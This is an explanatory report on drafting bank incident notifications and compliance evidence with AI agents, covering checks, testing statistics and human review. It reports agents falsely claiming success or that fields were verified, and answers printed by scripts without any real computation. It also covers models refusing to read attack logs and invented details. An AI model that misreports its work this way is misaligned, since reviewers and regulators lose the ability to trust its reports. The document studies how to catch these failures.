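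Giving a model more input can make it more likely to invent details. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested models that wrote detection rules for network attacks, and counted the rules containing network addresses or vulnerability numbers that had no basis in the input. The rate was 2.8% when the models received descriptions of the network and its vulnerabilities, and 12.9% when they also received code that exploits those vulnerabilities. The researchers suspect that models sometimes copied example addresses from the code. An agent writing an incident notification could similarly copy an address from a long security bulletin, though the study tested detection rules, not notifications.

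### Filling in a regulator's form

*Accelerating Incident Response* (Arrus, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in three sections of the form Italy's data protection authority uses for GDPR breach notifications. When a suspicious program is found on a device such as a camera or router, a classifier decides whether the program is of a type that steals data. If so, the system runs the program in an isolated environment and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then fills in the three sections, first from the smaller logs and then from the full record of network traffic. A person reviews the result and submits it.

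The model has to answer in a fixed schema that specifies the fields and the type of answer each one accepts, so the answers are easy to transfer to the official form. The researchers demonstrated the system on a single piece of malware and did not measure how many fields it filled in correctly. Their 96.7% accuracy figure applies only to the classifier that runs first. They also claim that the system greatly reduces preparation time, but they give no measured comparison.

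The isolated environment shows what the malware tries to do, but it contains none of the company's customer records and has no connection to the internet. In the demonstration, the malware disguised itself under another file name and probed more than 100 outside addresses for a way in. These facts help describe the attack, but the authority can't learn from them how many people's data were on the infected device or whether any of it left the company. If the model fills in those fields of the notification from the malware's behaviour alone, its entries are guesses, even if every field has the right format.

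### Having a model review the draft

Some firms will want a second model to review the report before a person does. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) tested this at Panasonic on reports from security operations centres, the teams that monitor a company's systems for attacks. Its checklist draws on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Practitioners wanted reports to state their assumptions and limits, because without these they couldn't judge whether the writer had understood the situation. This supports the labelled version of the bank's notification.

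The MESSALA system scores a report on the checklist in two ways, once from a general reading and once from detailed questions written for that report, then combines the results. On 755 checklist items from 50 reports, the rank correlation (1 means full agreement, 0 means no relation) between its scores and those of experienced staff ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, depending on the model. Scores with this level of agreement can help a team decide which reports to read first, but they are not reliable enough for approving a notification.

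In a second test, the researchers planted flaws in 44 good reports. MESSALA clearly identified 29, partly identified nine and missed six. The published detection rate of 86.4% includes the partial results. Without them, it is 66%. A simpler prompt clearly identified only 16. The researchers themselves judged whether the flaws had been identified.

The planted flaws were problems of reasoning and context, such as a conclusion without reasons or a recommendation that nobody could act on, not false facts. It is therefore unclear whether Okada and colleagues' system would notice if a report said an outage began at 09:40 instead of 08:40, and it probably couldn't without access to the logs. All 40 real reports in the scoring test also concluded that the alert was harmless, while a notification concerns an incident that has already caused damage. For the bank, such a reviewer would be most useful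 for spotting missing explanations.

### Drafting step by step

These results suggest a way of drafting that leaves the model less room to invent. For the Frankfurt bank, it would work as follows.

**Each incident should have a fresh session** containing only that incident's files. Cisco Talos found that deleting old files from an existing session isn't enough, and went further by running each prompt in its own session.

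The bank lists the records the agent may use, such as the transfer log, the incident ticket and the supplier's messages, and switches off web search. In the prompt, it instructs the agent to answer "unknown" if these records don't contain a fact. Past notifications should stay off the list, because they supply plausible details from other incidents. If the agent needs a style example, the bank can give it a blank template.

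**Each prompt should have one task.** One prompt finds the times of the incident, another collects the figures for affected clients, and a third lists what the supplier has said about the cause. If a date is wrong, the bank can see which prompt produced it and correct that step. But separate prompts can produce conflicting results. One may take the start of the outage from the transfer log and another from the supplier's email, so the results have to go into a single list where a person can settle the conflict.

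**Put each answer into a schema.** An entry for the affected clients could look like this:

```
{
  "field": "clients_affected",
  "value": 31000,
  "status": "confirmed",
  "source": "count of clients with failed transfers",
  "as_of": "2026-12-07T15:00+01:00"
}
```

A program can reject an entry that lacks a source or time zone, or whose status is not one of the three allowed. It can also require an "unknown" entry to have an empty value. This rule matters because a schema that accepts only a number may lead the model to make one up.

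A schema checks the form of an answer but not its truth, so an entry still passes if the agent writes 13,000 instead of 31,000 or names a source that it never opened. Di Filippo and colleagues found that the best models wrote detection rules with valid syntax up to 90% of the time, but experts considered only 37.5% of the rules they assessed correct and ready to use.

**A person verifies the facts before the agent writes the text.** They compare each entry with its source and decide the entry's status. This is easier with nine short entries than with a page of prose, although reviewers still have limited time and attention. Seeing the open questions also partly replaces the check that people lose when they no longer write the report themselves.

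To write the notification, the model receives only the approved entries from the verified list and turns them into sentences. An ordinary program inserts the numbers, names and times so that the model can't change them. A second program can flag any number or name in the finished text that isn't on the list.

These programs would not catch a change of meaning that leaves every name and figure correct. For example, the model might write that the supplier "has withdrawn" the update when the list has "is preparing to withdraw". It could also drop "about" from "about 38,000" or present a suspected cause as the confirmed cause. The person who approves the notification should therefore compare its verbs and qualifiers with the list as carefully as its figures.

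## Testing the agent and checking its output automatically

A bank can measure its agent's error rate before an incident by testing the agent on cases whose facts are settled. It can't do this during an incident because it doesn't yet know the right answers, but ordinary programs can check each entry before a person reads it.

### Building the test cases

Past incidents are the most realistic test material. The bank gives the agent the logs, tickets and messages that existed when the first notification was due, and compares the draft with what the investigation later established. It has to remove everything written after that deadline, because a closing comment that states the root cause would give the agent information nobody had at the time.

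The answer key needs checking too, because the bank's old filings may be wrong. Research benchmarks have the same problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They used only 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in one benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Accuracy was clearly higher without the faulty tasks.

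Scoring should depend on the facts in an agent's output, not its wording. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu trained a small model to recommend responses to cyberattacks. Training raised its accuracy on 500 incidents held back for testing from 16% to 89%. But the model already chose the right type of action well before training, with an F1 score of 93%, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to the model learning the style of the reference answers.

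The bank can also test the agent by deliberately damaging a good case. In a copy of the December outage, it could change the start time in the supplier's email to 09:40 and leave 08:40 in the transfer log. A good agent would report the conflict. If the bank deletes the count of affected clients, the agent should report the count as "unknown". Rabanser and colleagues similarly made tools fail at random, and most models coped well. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, so the bank should also vary the wording of its tickets. However, the researchers measured whether the agent still finished its task, and sometimes an agent shouldn't finish if it can't reach the transfer log.

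Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent did the work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four more checks to results that a benchmark of long professional tasks had already scored as passes. They reran the scoring program on the saved output, traced each answer to the command or file it came from, compared the agent's closing message with the actual result, and ran each task five more times. Of 84 passes by five models, only 19 cleared all four checks. On a second benchmark, 76 of 180 did.

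The tracing check matters most for compliance evidence. On the first benchmark, 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 had no traceable computation behind the answer, compared with 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Those untraced answers were correct in the test, but a bank can't count on them being correct when the figures exist only in its own systems. The bank should therefore check the tool log to see whether the agent opened the transfer log before it gave the start time.

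### What a clean test proves

An agent with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)^100 chance of completing 100 independent cases without an error. At an error rate of 3%, that chance is just under 5%, so an agent that makes no errors in 100 cases has an error rate of at most about 3%, at 95% confidence. A rate well above 3% is hard to reconcile with that result, but any lower rate remains possible.

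Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains this "rule of three", which medical researchers use when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. To show an error rate below 1%, the bank needs about 300 clean cases. One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the bank would then need about 475 cases in total, with no second error, to bring it back below 1%.

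A bank can't get this many test cases from real incidents, since the average bank has only about one major incident every two years. Even twenty tests without an error would be consistent with an error rate as high as 14%. The bank therefore has to construct most of its cases, and the limit on the error rate then applies only to incidents that resemble them.

The bank also can't count the 25 fields in each of 12 notifications as 300 separate cases, because many fields depend on the same facts. Smaller groups within the test have weaker limits. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. If 40 of the bank's 300 cases involve a supplier and the test finds no errors, the error rate for supplier incidents could still be up to about 7%.

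A test that finds no errors is weak evidence that a draft is accurate unless the tester looked hard for them. For example, a tester who compares the draft only with the incident ticket will miss every mistake the draft copied from the ticket.

The bank has to repeat the test when the vendor updates the model. Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5's results were more stable than Opus 5's on one benchmark and less stable on the other.

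### Running the same case again

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the choice of a task from the repeated attempts at it. Running an agent 300 times on one incident shows how consistent its results are on that incident, but the runs aren't 300 independent cases, so measuring how it handles other incidents requires testing it on new ones.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sediqin and colleagues attribute 78% of the variation in scores to differences between tasks and the rest to differences between runs. If the bank's results vary in the same proportions, running 60 incidents five times each gives 300 results but only about as much information as 73 independent cases (300 / (1 + 4 × 0.78) ≈ 73).

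Tests still need to be repeated because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. In five runs of the same 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models they tested, even though they turned off deliberate randomness where possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

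If two runs disagree, the bank should find out which entries changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists ambiguous instructions among the causes of unreliable behaviour, and the bank can fix ambiguous instructions. For example, if some runs put the start of the outage at 08:40 and others at 08:50, the prompt may not specify whether "start" means the faulty update or the moment the supplier recognised the problem.

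### Cisco Talos's comparison of 66 settings

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a comparison of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Each model examined the same 80,054 log records, which covered six hours at a company, and judged whether they were real or synthetic. All the records were synthetic, but the models were told in the prompt that they might be real.

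The models gave a score from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic), so higher was better. Each answered in four separate roles, such as threat hunter and network analyst, and the average of the four made one panel score. Cisco Talos planned five panels for each combination and ranked the combinations by their median. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first six places:

| Reasoning setting | Median | Range over five panels | Cost per panel |
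|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | $5.45 |
| Medium | 81.50 | 80.25–88.75 | $15.24 |
| High | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | $28.58 |
| Extra high | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | $38.55 |
| Max | 90.00 | 88.75–92.75 | $53.88 |
| Ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | $55.48 |

The high setting had a better median than the medium setting, but its worst panel was ten points lower. A bank that can file only one first notification may prefer the medium setting because its worst result was better.

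More reasoning cost more without reliably improving the score. Sol did worse at the max reasoning setting than at extra high. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, scored lower with every increase in reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 gained eight points between medium and high, then lost 9.5 at the next level.

Some combinations of model and setting often produced no usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required format in 10 of 27 attempts at high and 15 of 29 at max, but never at low or medium. Claude Sonnet 5 never refused at the two lowest settings but refused five times at max. Cisco Talos left out Anthropic's Fable because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though the account had relaxed limits for security professionals. A bank needs another model or a person ready to take over if its agent refuses to read attack logs two hours before a deadline.

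Telling synthetic logs from real ones uses many of the same tools and methods as an investigation, but it is only a proxy for one and doesn't test notifications. Because the test contained no real logs, a program that always answered 100 would have come first, and the scores don't measure how often a model would mistake real logs for synthetic ones. Five panels are also too few to reveal occasional failures reliably, since a setting that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing all five. Cisco Talos recommends that organisations copy the method to test their own tasks, prompts and tools.

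### Checks on each draft

Testing gives an average, and the bank also needs to know whether today's draft is right. It can run a series of checks, starting with the cheapest and most certain. Suppose the agent's draft of the Frankfurt notification contains six errors:

| Error in the draft | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| The classification time has no time zone | Schema validation |
| 13,000 clients affected by 15:00, instead of 31,000 | Repeating the query |
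| 31,000 of 240,000 clients given as 8% | Recalculation |
| The supplier "has withdrawn" the update | Comparison with the cited message |
| No mention of the exposed account statements | Second model |
| "There was no malicious activity" | Stop for missing evidence |

Schema validation can check the format of each field and compare fields with one another. For example, it can reject a date in a field for money, or a classification time earlier than the start of the outage. If an entry fails, the program can have the agent try again, but only once or twice, because an agent that has to keep trying until it passes may enter any value that fits the schema.

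The next check uses a separate program to repeat the agent's query and compare the results. The program must use the same cut-off time, because the number of affected clients kept growing after 15:00. It should also fetch the figure itself rather than accept the output of a script the agent wrote. Sediqin and colleagues tested this weakness by inserting correct answers into runs that their tracing check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 answers that had no source, but only 2 of 45 that a script had written. A script that only prints "31,000" can look the same in the record as one that counts clients. Repeating a query won't show whether it reads the wrong table, so a person still has to approve the query in advance.

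A program can also recalculate every percentage, duration and deadline. It gets 13%, not 8%, for the share of affected clients. These checks raise almost no false alarms, but they depend on correct inputs. If the recorded submission time is wrong, the calculated deadline will be wrong too.

To check a citation, a program first confirms that the quoted words appear in the cited message, and then a model or a person decides whether they support the claim. Matching words is not enough for the second step. The supplier wrote that it was preparing to withdraw the update, so a program that looks for shared words would find "supplier", "withdraw" and "update" and accept the false version. The checker needs the whole message, because another sentence may qualify the quoted one. It should see no other documents, or it may use them to fill in support that the message lacks. Even a fully supported claim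 can be false if its source is wrong, as with the vendor's post that split DORA's initial notification in two.

A second model can look for what the draft leaves out, which is difficult for a fixed program. Panasonic's test with planted flaws suggests that this is also the least reliable of these checks. Models used as judges have particular trouble recognising false reports of success, because confident wording influences them. Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which no judge scored above 0.65 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In their own tests, false claims of success ranged from 17 of 97 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet 4.6, so an agent's note that it has "verified all fields" is not evidence that it did.

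Sediqin and colleagues had models label evidence by majority vote but used fixed rules for every verdict. Two of their four checks, re-scoring and repetition, accounted for 77% of the rejected passes on the first benchmark and 87% on the second. This supports running the fixed checks first and using the model for what remains.

The last check stops the agent when a statement has no evidence. The security team hasn't finished its log review, so the bank has no basis for ruling out an attack. This check should depend on whether the record exists, not on how confident the agent is. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success better than before, but that on general research tasks the models had hardly improved at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

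### An evidence gate

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, built a program that stands between an agent and the systems it can change. The agent proposes an action, and fixed rules decide whether it happens. No language model takes part in the decision. Each request states who wants to do what, to which system and for what purpose, and lists the supporting evidence. The program then works through three steps:

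1. If any rule prohibits the action, deny it, even if another rule allows it.
2. If a rule requires human review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action, send it to a person.
3. Otherwise, allow it.

The rules require particular types of evidence, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record. Each document also gets a separate score based on its source, its signature and whether it is current, and the program rejects documents that score below a threshold.

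The Frankfurt bank could require the incident manager's classification and the checked list of facts before the agent sends a notification. It could also send every notification request to a named person, even when both records are present. The program would deny any request by the agent to email client statements to an outside address.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, the program made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. When the researchers removed one rule at a time, the program wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the evidence requirement and 12.8% without the rule for unknown actions. These comparisons show that the rules serve different purposes. The 98.9% score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers generated the right answers from a policy with the same logic as the program.

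A smaller, more informative test used 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed on every one, which suggests that few were borderline. VeriWeave Govern matched them on 120. In the other 30, it asked for a review of an action that both people would have allowed. The published rate of needless reviews is 20% because it counts all 150 cases, but those 30 reviews held up 37.5% of the 80 permissible actions. Two established policy programs also matched the people on 120 cases, and Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, matched them on 146.

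Neither VeriWeave Govern nor Gemma allowed anything that the people would have stopped. But only 70 cases called for a review or a denial, so by the rule of three, either could still wrongly approve about 4% of such cases. The fixed program has the advantage of making repeatable decisions, but it also requests needless reviews. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that staff who get too many of these may approve them mechanically or bypass the gate.

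VeriWeave Govern controls actions but doesn't test whether statements are true. A notification that gave the number of clients as 13,000 when it was really 31,000 would pass if the required records were present, signed and current. The gate should therefore run after the other checks, where it can also require proof that they ran.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 statements from a company's compliance files, of which 20 are wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong statements and flags 5% of the correct ones.

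| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are correct, or about 27%, because the 5% false positive rate applies to 49 times as many statements as the 90% detection rate.

The checker is still useful because a reviewer can examine 67 statements instead of 1,000, and the error rate among the rest falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But two wrong statements have now passed a check, so a reviewer may trust them more.

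When the agent makes fewer errors, each flag is less likely to be real. If only five of the 1,000 statements are wrong, the same checker raises about 54 flags, of which four or five are real. Reducing false flags helps more than catching a few extra errors. If the checker flagged 1% of sound statements instead of 5%, it would raise about 28 flags on the original files, and 18 of them would be real.

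The bank can estimate both rates with planted errors, but it needs many of them. A checker that catches 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 68% to 99%.

### Why two models may share an error

A second judge may not find the two missed errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models each missed 10% of errors independently, both would miss only 1% of them.

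*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. This makes a model less reliable as a judge of another model's output, because it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

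*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

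At that correlation, two judges that each miss 10% of errors would both miss about 6% of them (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9). Adding the second judge would reduce the average number missed among the 20 wrong statements from 2 to 1.2. If the bank followed up every flag from either judge, and the judges' false alarms were equally correlated, it would also have to check about 20 more false alarms. The correlation may differ for notifications, since Hossain and colleagues tested judgments about pairs of general responses.

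Using a less similar model helps somewhat. The errors of these leading models had little in common with those of small open models. Adding five small models to a group of six leading ones doubled the independent information on one dataset. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, the mixed group did better.

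Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause, but similar training material is a plausible explanation. Many web pages describe 72-hour limits that start when a company becomes aware of an incident, as under the GDPR and NIS2. Two models that learned from these pages could both wrongly accept a DORA intermediate deadline counted from awareness. They could also share an error because they read the same flawed document.

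Unwritten rules are another possible cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model, and listed unwritten rules among the explanations. If the bank counts a company with 40 users as one client but has never written this down, both models may count 40 clients.

Asking the agent's own model to check its work is likely to be weaker still. Hammar and colleagues had their model simulate the results of following its advice and discard any recommendations that didn't help. They call this filtering "inherently imperfect" because it depends on the same model's predictions.

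A check that uses different information is usually more useful than one that uses a different model. A program that counts clients from the transfer log doesn't depend on either model's interpretation of the ticket. If no such program is possible, the bank can run both models on its planted errors and count how many they both miss.

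## Reviewing the agent's work within the time available

After the automatic checks, a person still has to answer some questions, such as whether the draft turns a supplier's cautious statement into a firm one. In an audit, the reviewer may have weeks to do this. After a major incident, a bank must send the first notification within four hours of classifying the incident, and the reviewer can't start until there is a draft.

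### Forty claims in four hours

Suppose the Frankfurt bank's first notification contains 40 factual claims. For each one, the reviewer opens the source, finds the right entry, compares it with the draft and records the result. If that takes three minutes per claim, checking the whole notification takes 40 × 3 = 120 minutes, or half of the four hours.

The same faulty update might also stop transfers at the bank's Austrian subsidiary, which has its own licence and supervisor. A second notification with 40 claims would take another two hours to review. One reviewer would then spend all four hours reading, with no time left to gather facts, write the drafts or correct mistakes.

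| Time per claim | One notification (40 claims) | Two notifications (80 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Three minutes is an assumption. Confirming a start time in a log may take one minute, while confirming a client count could take ten if the reviewer has to ask the person who ran the query.

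A second reviewer would halve the waiting time. But during an outage, the people who can read the transfer log are usually busy restoring the service, so the bank should train a few reviewers who have no role in repairs.

The facts also change during the review. In the Frankfurt example, the supplier reported the exposed account statements at 17:00, two hours after classification. If a reviewer had just finished reading the draft, rereading all 40 claims would take until 19:00, when the notification is due.

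### Marking the claims to check first

The bank can shorten the task by marking three kinds of claims:

- Changed: the claim is new or different since the reviewer last read it.
- Unsupported: the claim has no source, or the automatic checks couldn't match it to one.
- High-consequence: an error would change what the supervisor does or when the bank must act. Examples are whether the bank suspects an attack and whether the outage affects other countries.

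A program can apply the first two marks by comparing versions and looking for sources. Compliance staff should write the list of high-consequence fields in advance, so that the agent doesn't decide which of its own claims deserve attention.

Suppose 5 of the 40 claims have changed, 6 are unsupported and 8 are high-consequence. Some have more than one mark, so 14 claims need a full check, which takes 42 minutes. The reviewer skims the other 26 claims for 15 seconds each and spends ten minutes looking for anything the draft has left out. The review takes just under an hour, so one person could review both notifications in two hours.

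Nobody has compared the 26 unmarked claims with their sources. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98^26, or about 41%. If the automatic checks have already cut the error rate to 0.2%, as in the earlier example of a checker, that chance falls to about 5%. The safety of marking therefore depends on the checks that run before it. The reviewer could also check five of the unmarked claims at random, but if one of the 26 is wrong, that sample has only a 19% chance of including it.

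Reviewers may also assume that an unmarked claim is correct. The bank could reduce this risk by labelling these claims "not checked by a person", which is more accurate than leaving them blank or showing a green tick.

Marks on the draft can't draw attention to a claim that is missing from it. TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Enhesa, which sells regulatory information, gives the example of a model that names the right law but misses a separate rule covering the last 5% of the question. The answer passes review because everything in it is correct. The reviewer therefore needs the ten minutes for omissions, and should spend them with the incident ticket and the blank form rather than the draft.

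### Why reviewers accept wrong statements

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers have long observed it in pilots and doctors. A reviewer with this bias may approve a false statement, or fail to look for a problem because the agent didn't raise one.

Fluent text makes both mistakes more likely because it removes a warning sign. When a tired colleague writes a report, readers see the typos and broken sentences and know to be careful. The model's report in Cisco Talos's blind review had few typos, so its readers would have had no such warning of a wrong fact. Reviewers can still catch some errors in fluent text. Google's analysts, for example, corrected facts in many of the model's drafts.

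*DORA Compliance on Autopilot*, a paper by D3 Security, which sells an AI system for investigating security alerts, recommends showing the agent's confidence to direct reviewers' attention to weak claims. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. The models in Mariyanayagam's clause-matching test were often highly confident in wrong answers, so a reviewer who checked only the low ratings would have missed those errors.

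An agent's high confidence also annoys the people who have to check its work. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* describes a survey of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, a software vendor. Two-thirds said their most common frustration with AI was confident answers based on incorrect data.

A reviewer with 30 minutes to check 40 claims has 45 seconds for each, which is often too short to open a source and find the right line. The reviewer can then judge only whether the claim sounds plausible, and language models are very good at writing plausible claims. If an incident started at 08:40, a report that gives the start time as 09:40 will sound just as reasonable.

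Showing the source should help most when it saves the reviewer a search. The draft could display the log line "08:40 transfer service unavailable" next to the claim, so the reviewer can compare the two in a few seconds. A link alone is less useful and may do harm, because a busy reviewer can take its presence as proof of the claim.

Another method is to ask the reviewer for an independent judgement first. The reviewer reads the log and writes down the start time before seeing the draft, so they can't copy the agent's answer. A program then compares the two answers. This takes longer than reading a finished claim, so the bank might reserve it for four or five high-consequence facts. It won't help if the log is wrong, because the reviewer and the agent will then make the same mistake.

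A bank can test whether either method works for its own staff by planting errors in old notifications and randomly assigning reviewers to different versions of the screen. It would need about 80 planted errors per method to distinguish one that catches 80% of errors from one that catches 60%. The reviewers should have a realistic time limit, since a method that works without time pressure may fail an hour before a deadline.

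### How Co-Investigator AI divides the work

Checking an agent's draft of a suspicious activity report can take as much time as the draft saved. US financial firms must normally file these reports within 30 days of detecting possible financial crime. The hardest part is the narrative, which explains who did what, when, where and how. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, estimates that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes.

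In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first had general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 draft reports from raw case data. The drafts were coherent for simple cases, but in cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when instructed not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time the models had saved.

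The researchers then built a system that gives each agent a narrower job:

1. Software turns transactions, customer records and alerts into structured summaries, and a filter masks sensitive details before any outside model receives them.
2. Statistical models rank the likely types of crime, such as a romance scam or the exploitation of an elderly customer.
3. A planning agent starts the specialist agents that the case needs. One looks for unusual payment volumes, for example, and another for links to high-risk countries.
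4. A writing agent combines their findings into a draft.
5. A validation agent compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the original data, and flags mismatches and omissions.
6. A human investigator edits the draft, and the system uses the corrections in later versions.

Naik and colleagues avoided an "approve-and-go" design, in which the investigator would only accept or reject a finished report. An investigator who has to complete a narrative is more likely to notice a gap than one who only signs a finished one. But the agents have already chosen which transactions look important, so the investigator may never see a relevant payment that the agents left out.

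The published saving of "around 61%" in investigators' time comes from opinion ratings rather than measured time. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the efficiency gain from 1 to 5, and their average was 3.06, which is 61% of 5. Even the lowest possible rating would have counted as a 20% saving. The researchers calculated the 70% figure for completeness the same way, and they didn't report how many false statements remained in the drafts.

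Gabani found the same lack of measurement across this field. None of the 18 fraud and investigation sources in that review cleanly reports the time or cost of each decision. Most of the evidence on investigation agents comes from three systems, including Co-Investigator AI.

The division of work could still suit incident reports, especially the separate check of dates and amounts. But a bank that has to notify its supervisor within four hours can't spend an afternoon rewriting a narrative, as an investigator with a 30-day limit can. At the top of FinCEN's range, the final stages alone would take more than four hours.

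### Five ways to organise the review

| Design | What it catches | What it costs | When it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every filing | Errors that show when the reviewer compares the draft with its sources | About two hours per filing | The reviewer has seen many correct drafts and stops opening the sources |
| A person approves only filings above a risk threshold | Errors in the filings that the system rates as risky | A full review of a few filings | Staff raise the threshold to shorten the queue |
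| Staff check a sample afterwards | Errors that the agent repeats | A fixed number of hours each month | Staff correct the sampled items but not the cause |
| Two people review each filing | Some errors that one person misses | Twice the working hours | Each reviewer relies on the other |
| The agent files a minimal notice and a person reviews the next report | A deadline that the bank would otherwise miss | Some false or premature notices | The reviewer copies the notice into the report unchecked |

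Reviewing and approving every incident notification would take an average bank about three hours a year, assuming about one major incident every two years, three reports per incident and two hours per report. The harder part is having a reviewer free for two hours when a report is due. Reviewers will also get so little practice that the bank should run drills.

If the payment firm has 200 controls and the agent makes ten claims about each every quarter, its compliance evidence will contain 8,000 claims a year. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 400 hours. Executives surveyed by Datarails estimated that checking takes up 26% of the working week in finance departments. A team that spends a day or more each week on checking will look for shortcuts.

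The stage at which someone approves the work also matters. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) reports a Sapio Research survey of 1,000 senior leaders, in which 40% of large companies had an AI-related compliance or governance issue within a year. The leaders said that process problems contributed to 84% of the incidents. According to the researchers, companies add AI to workflows designed for people, which leaves checks at the wrong point. A manager's signature at the end of the process made sense when a colleague had read every log while writing the report. If an agent writes the report, someone needs to check the facts before the agent drafts it.

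**A risk threshold** lets reviewers concentrate on fewer filings. Moody's *Human in the loop* describes companies moving towards having people handle complex, high-risk work and AI handle repetitive, low-risk work. In the ACA Group survey, 81% of respondents agreed that their compliance oversight matches the risk of the AI activity.

An error by the agent can also lower the risk rating. If the agent treats a missing client count as zero, for example, the incident looks minor, falls below the threshold and gets no review. The threshold should therefore depend on facts that the agent can't easily get wrong, such as whether the document goes to an authority. Reviewers would then check every notification but skip routine exports of user accounts.

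**Sampling after the event** suits such exports. If 2% of the agent's items are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 149 raises that chance to 95%. Once staff find an error, they can search for others with the same cause and correct them before the auditor signs an opinion. Sampling comes too late for a notification, because the supervisor may already have acted on the false statement.

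Two-person review helps less than multiplying the reviewers' miss rates suggests. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, both will miss 9% if their misses are independent, but about 20% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they both trust the same draft. The second reviewer should start from the logs and tickets without seeing the first reviewer's comments. When time is short, one reviewer could compare the claims with their sources while the other looks for omissions, although each claim would then get only one careful reading.

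Some companies use a second AI tool to review AI output. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. Only 29% verify AI output most of the time, while 36% check it with a different AI tool. Models tend to make the same errors, so a second tool is less independent, and a weaker safeguard, than it appears.

All of these designs can become less effective even if the procedure stays the same. ACA Group warns that human review can become "a procedural exercise rather than an effective control", and 26% of the firms in its survey review AI output only on an ad hoc basis. A bank can detect this problem by recording how long each review takes and which sources the reviewer opens. Someone who approves 40 claims in four minutes has not reviewed them. The bank can also test more directly whether reviewers catch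 errors by occasionally planting one in a practice draft.

### Whether skipping checks leads to fines

In a survey covered by Compliance Week, about a third of organisations said they already use AI for regulatory reporting. It would help to know whether those that check its output have fewer problems.

*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) reported in November that teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that don't. The sponsor was probably Enhesa. In October, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) opened with Enhesa's count of 22,000 regulatory changes in the previous year and made a matching claim about a survey of sustainability, compliance, legal, and health and safety staff at multinational companies. In that survey, 40% of compliance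 teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

Enhesa competes with general AI models as a source of regulatory information, so it has a commercial interest in the result. That is a reason to look closely at the numbers, though it doesn't make the result false.

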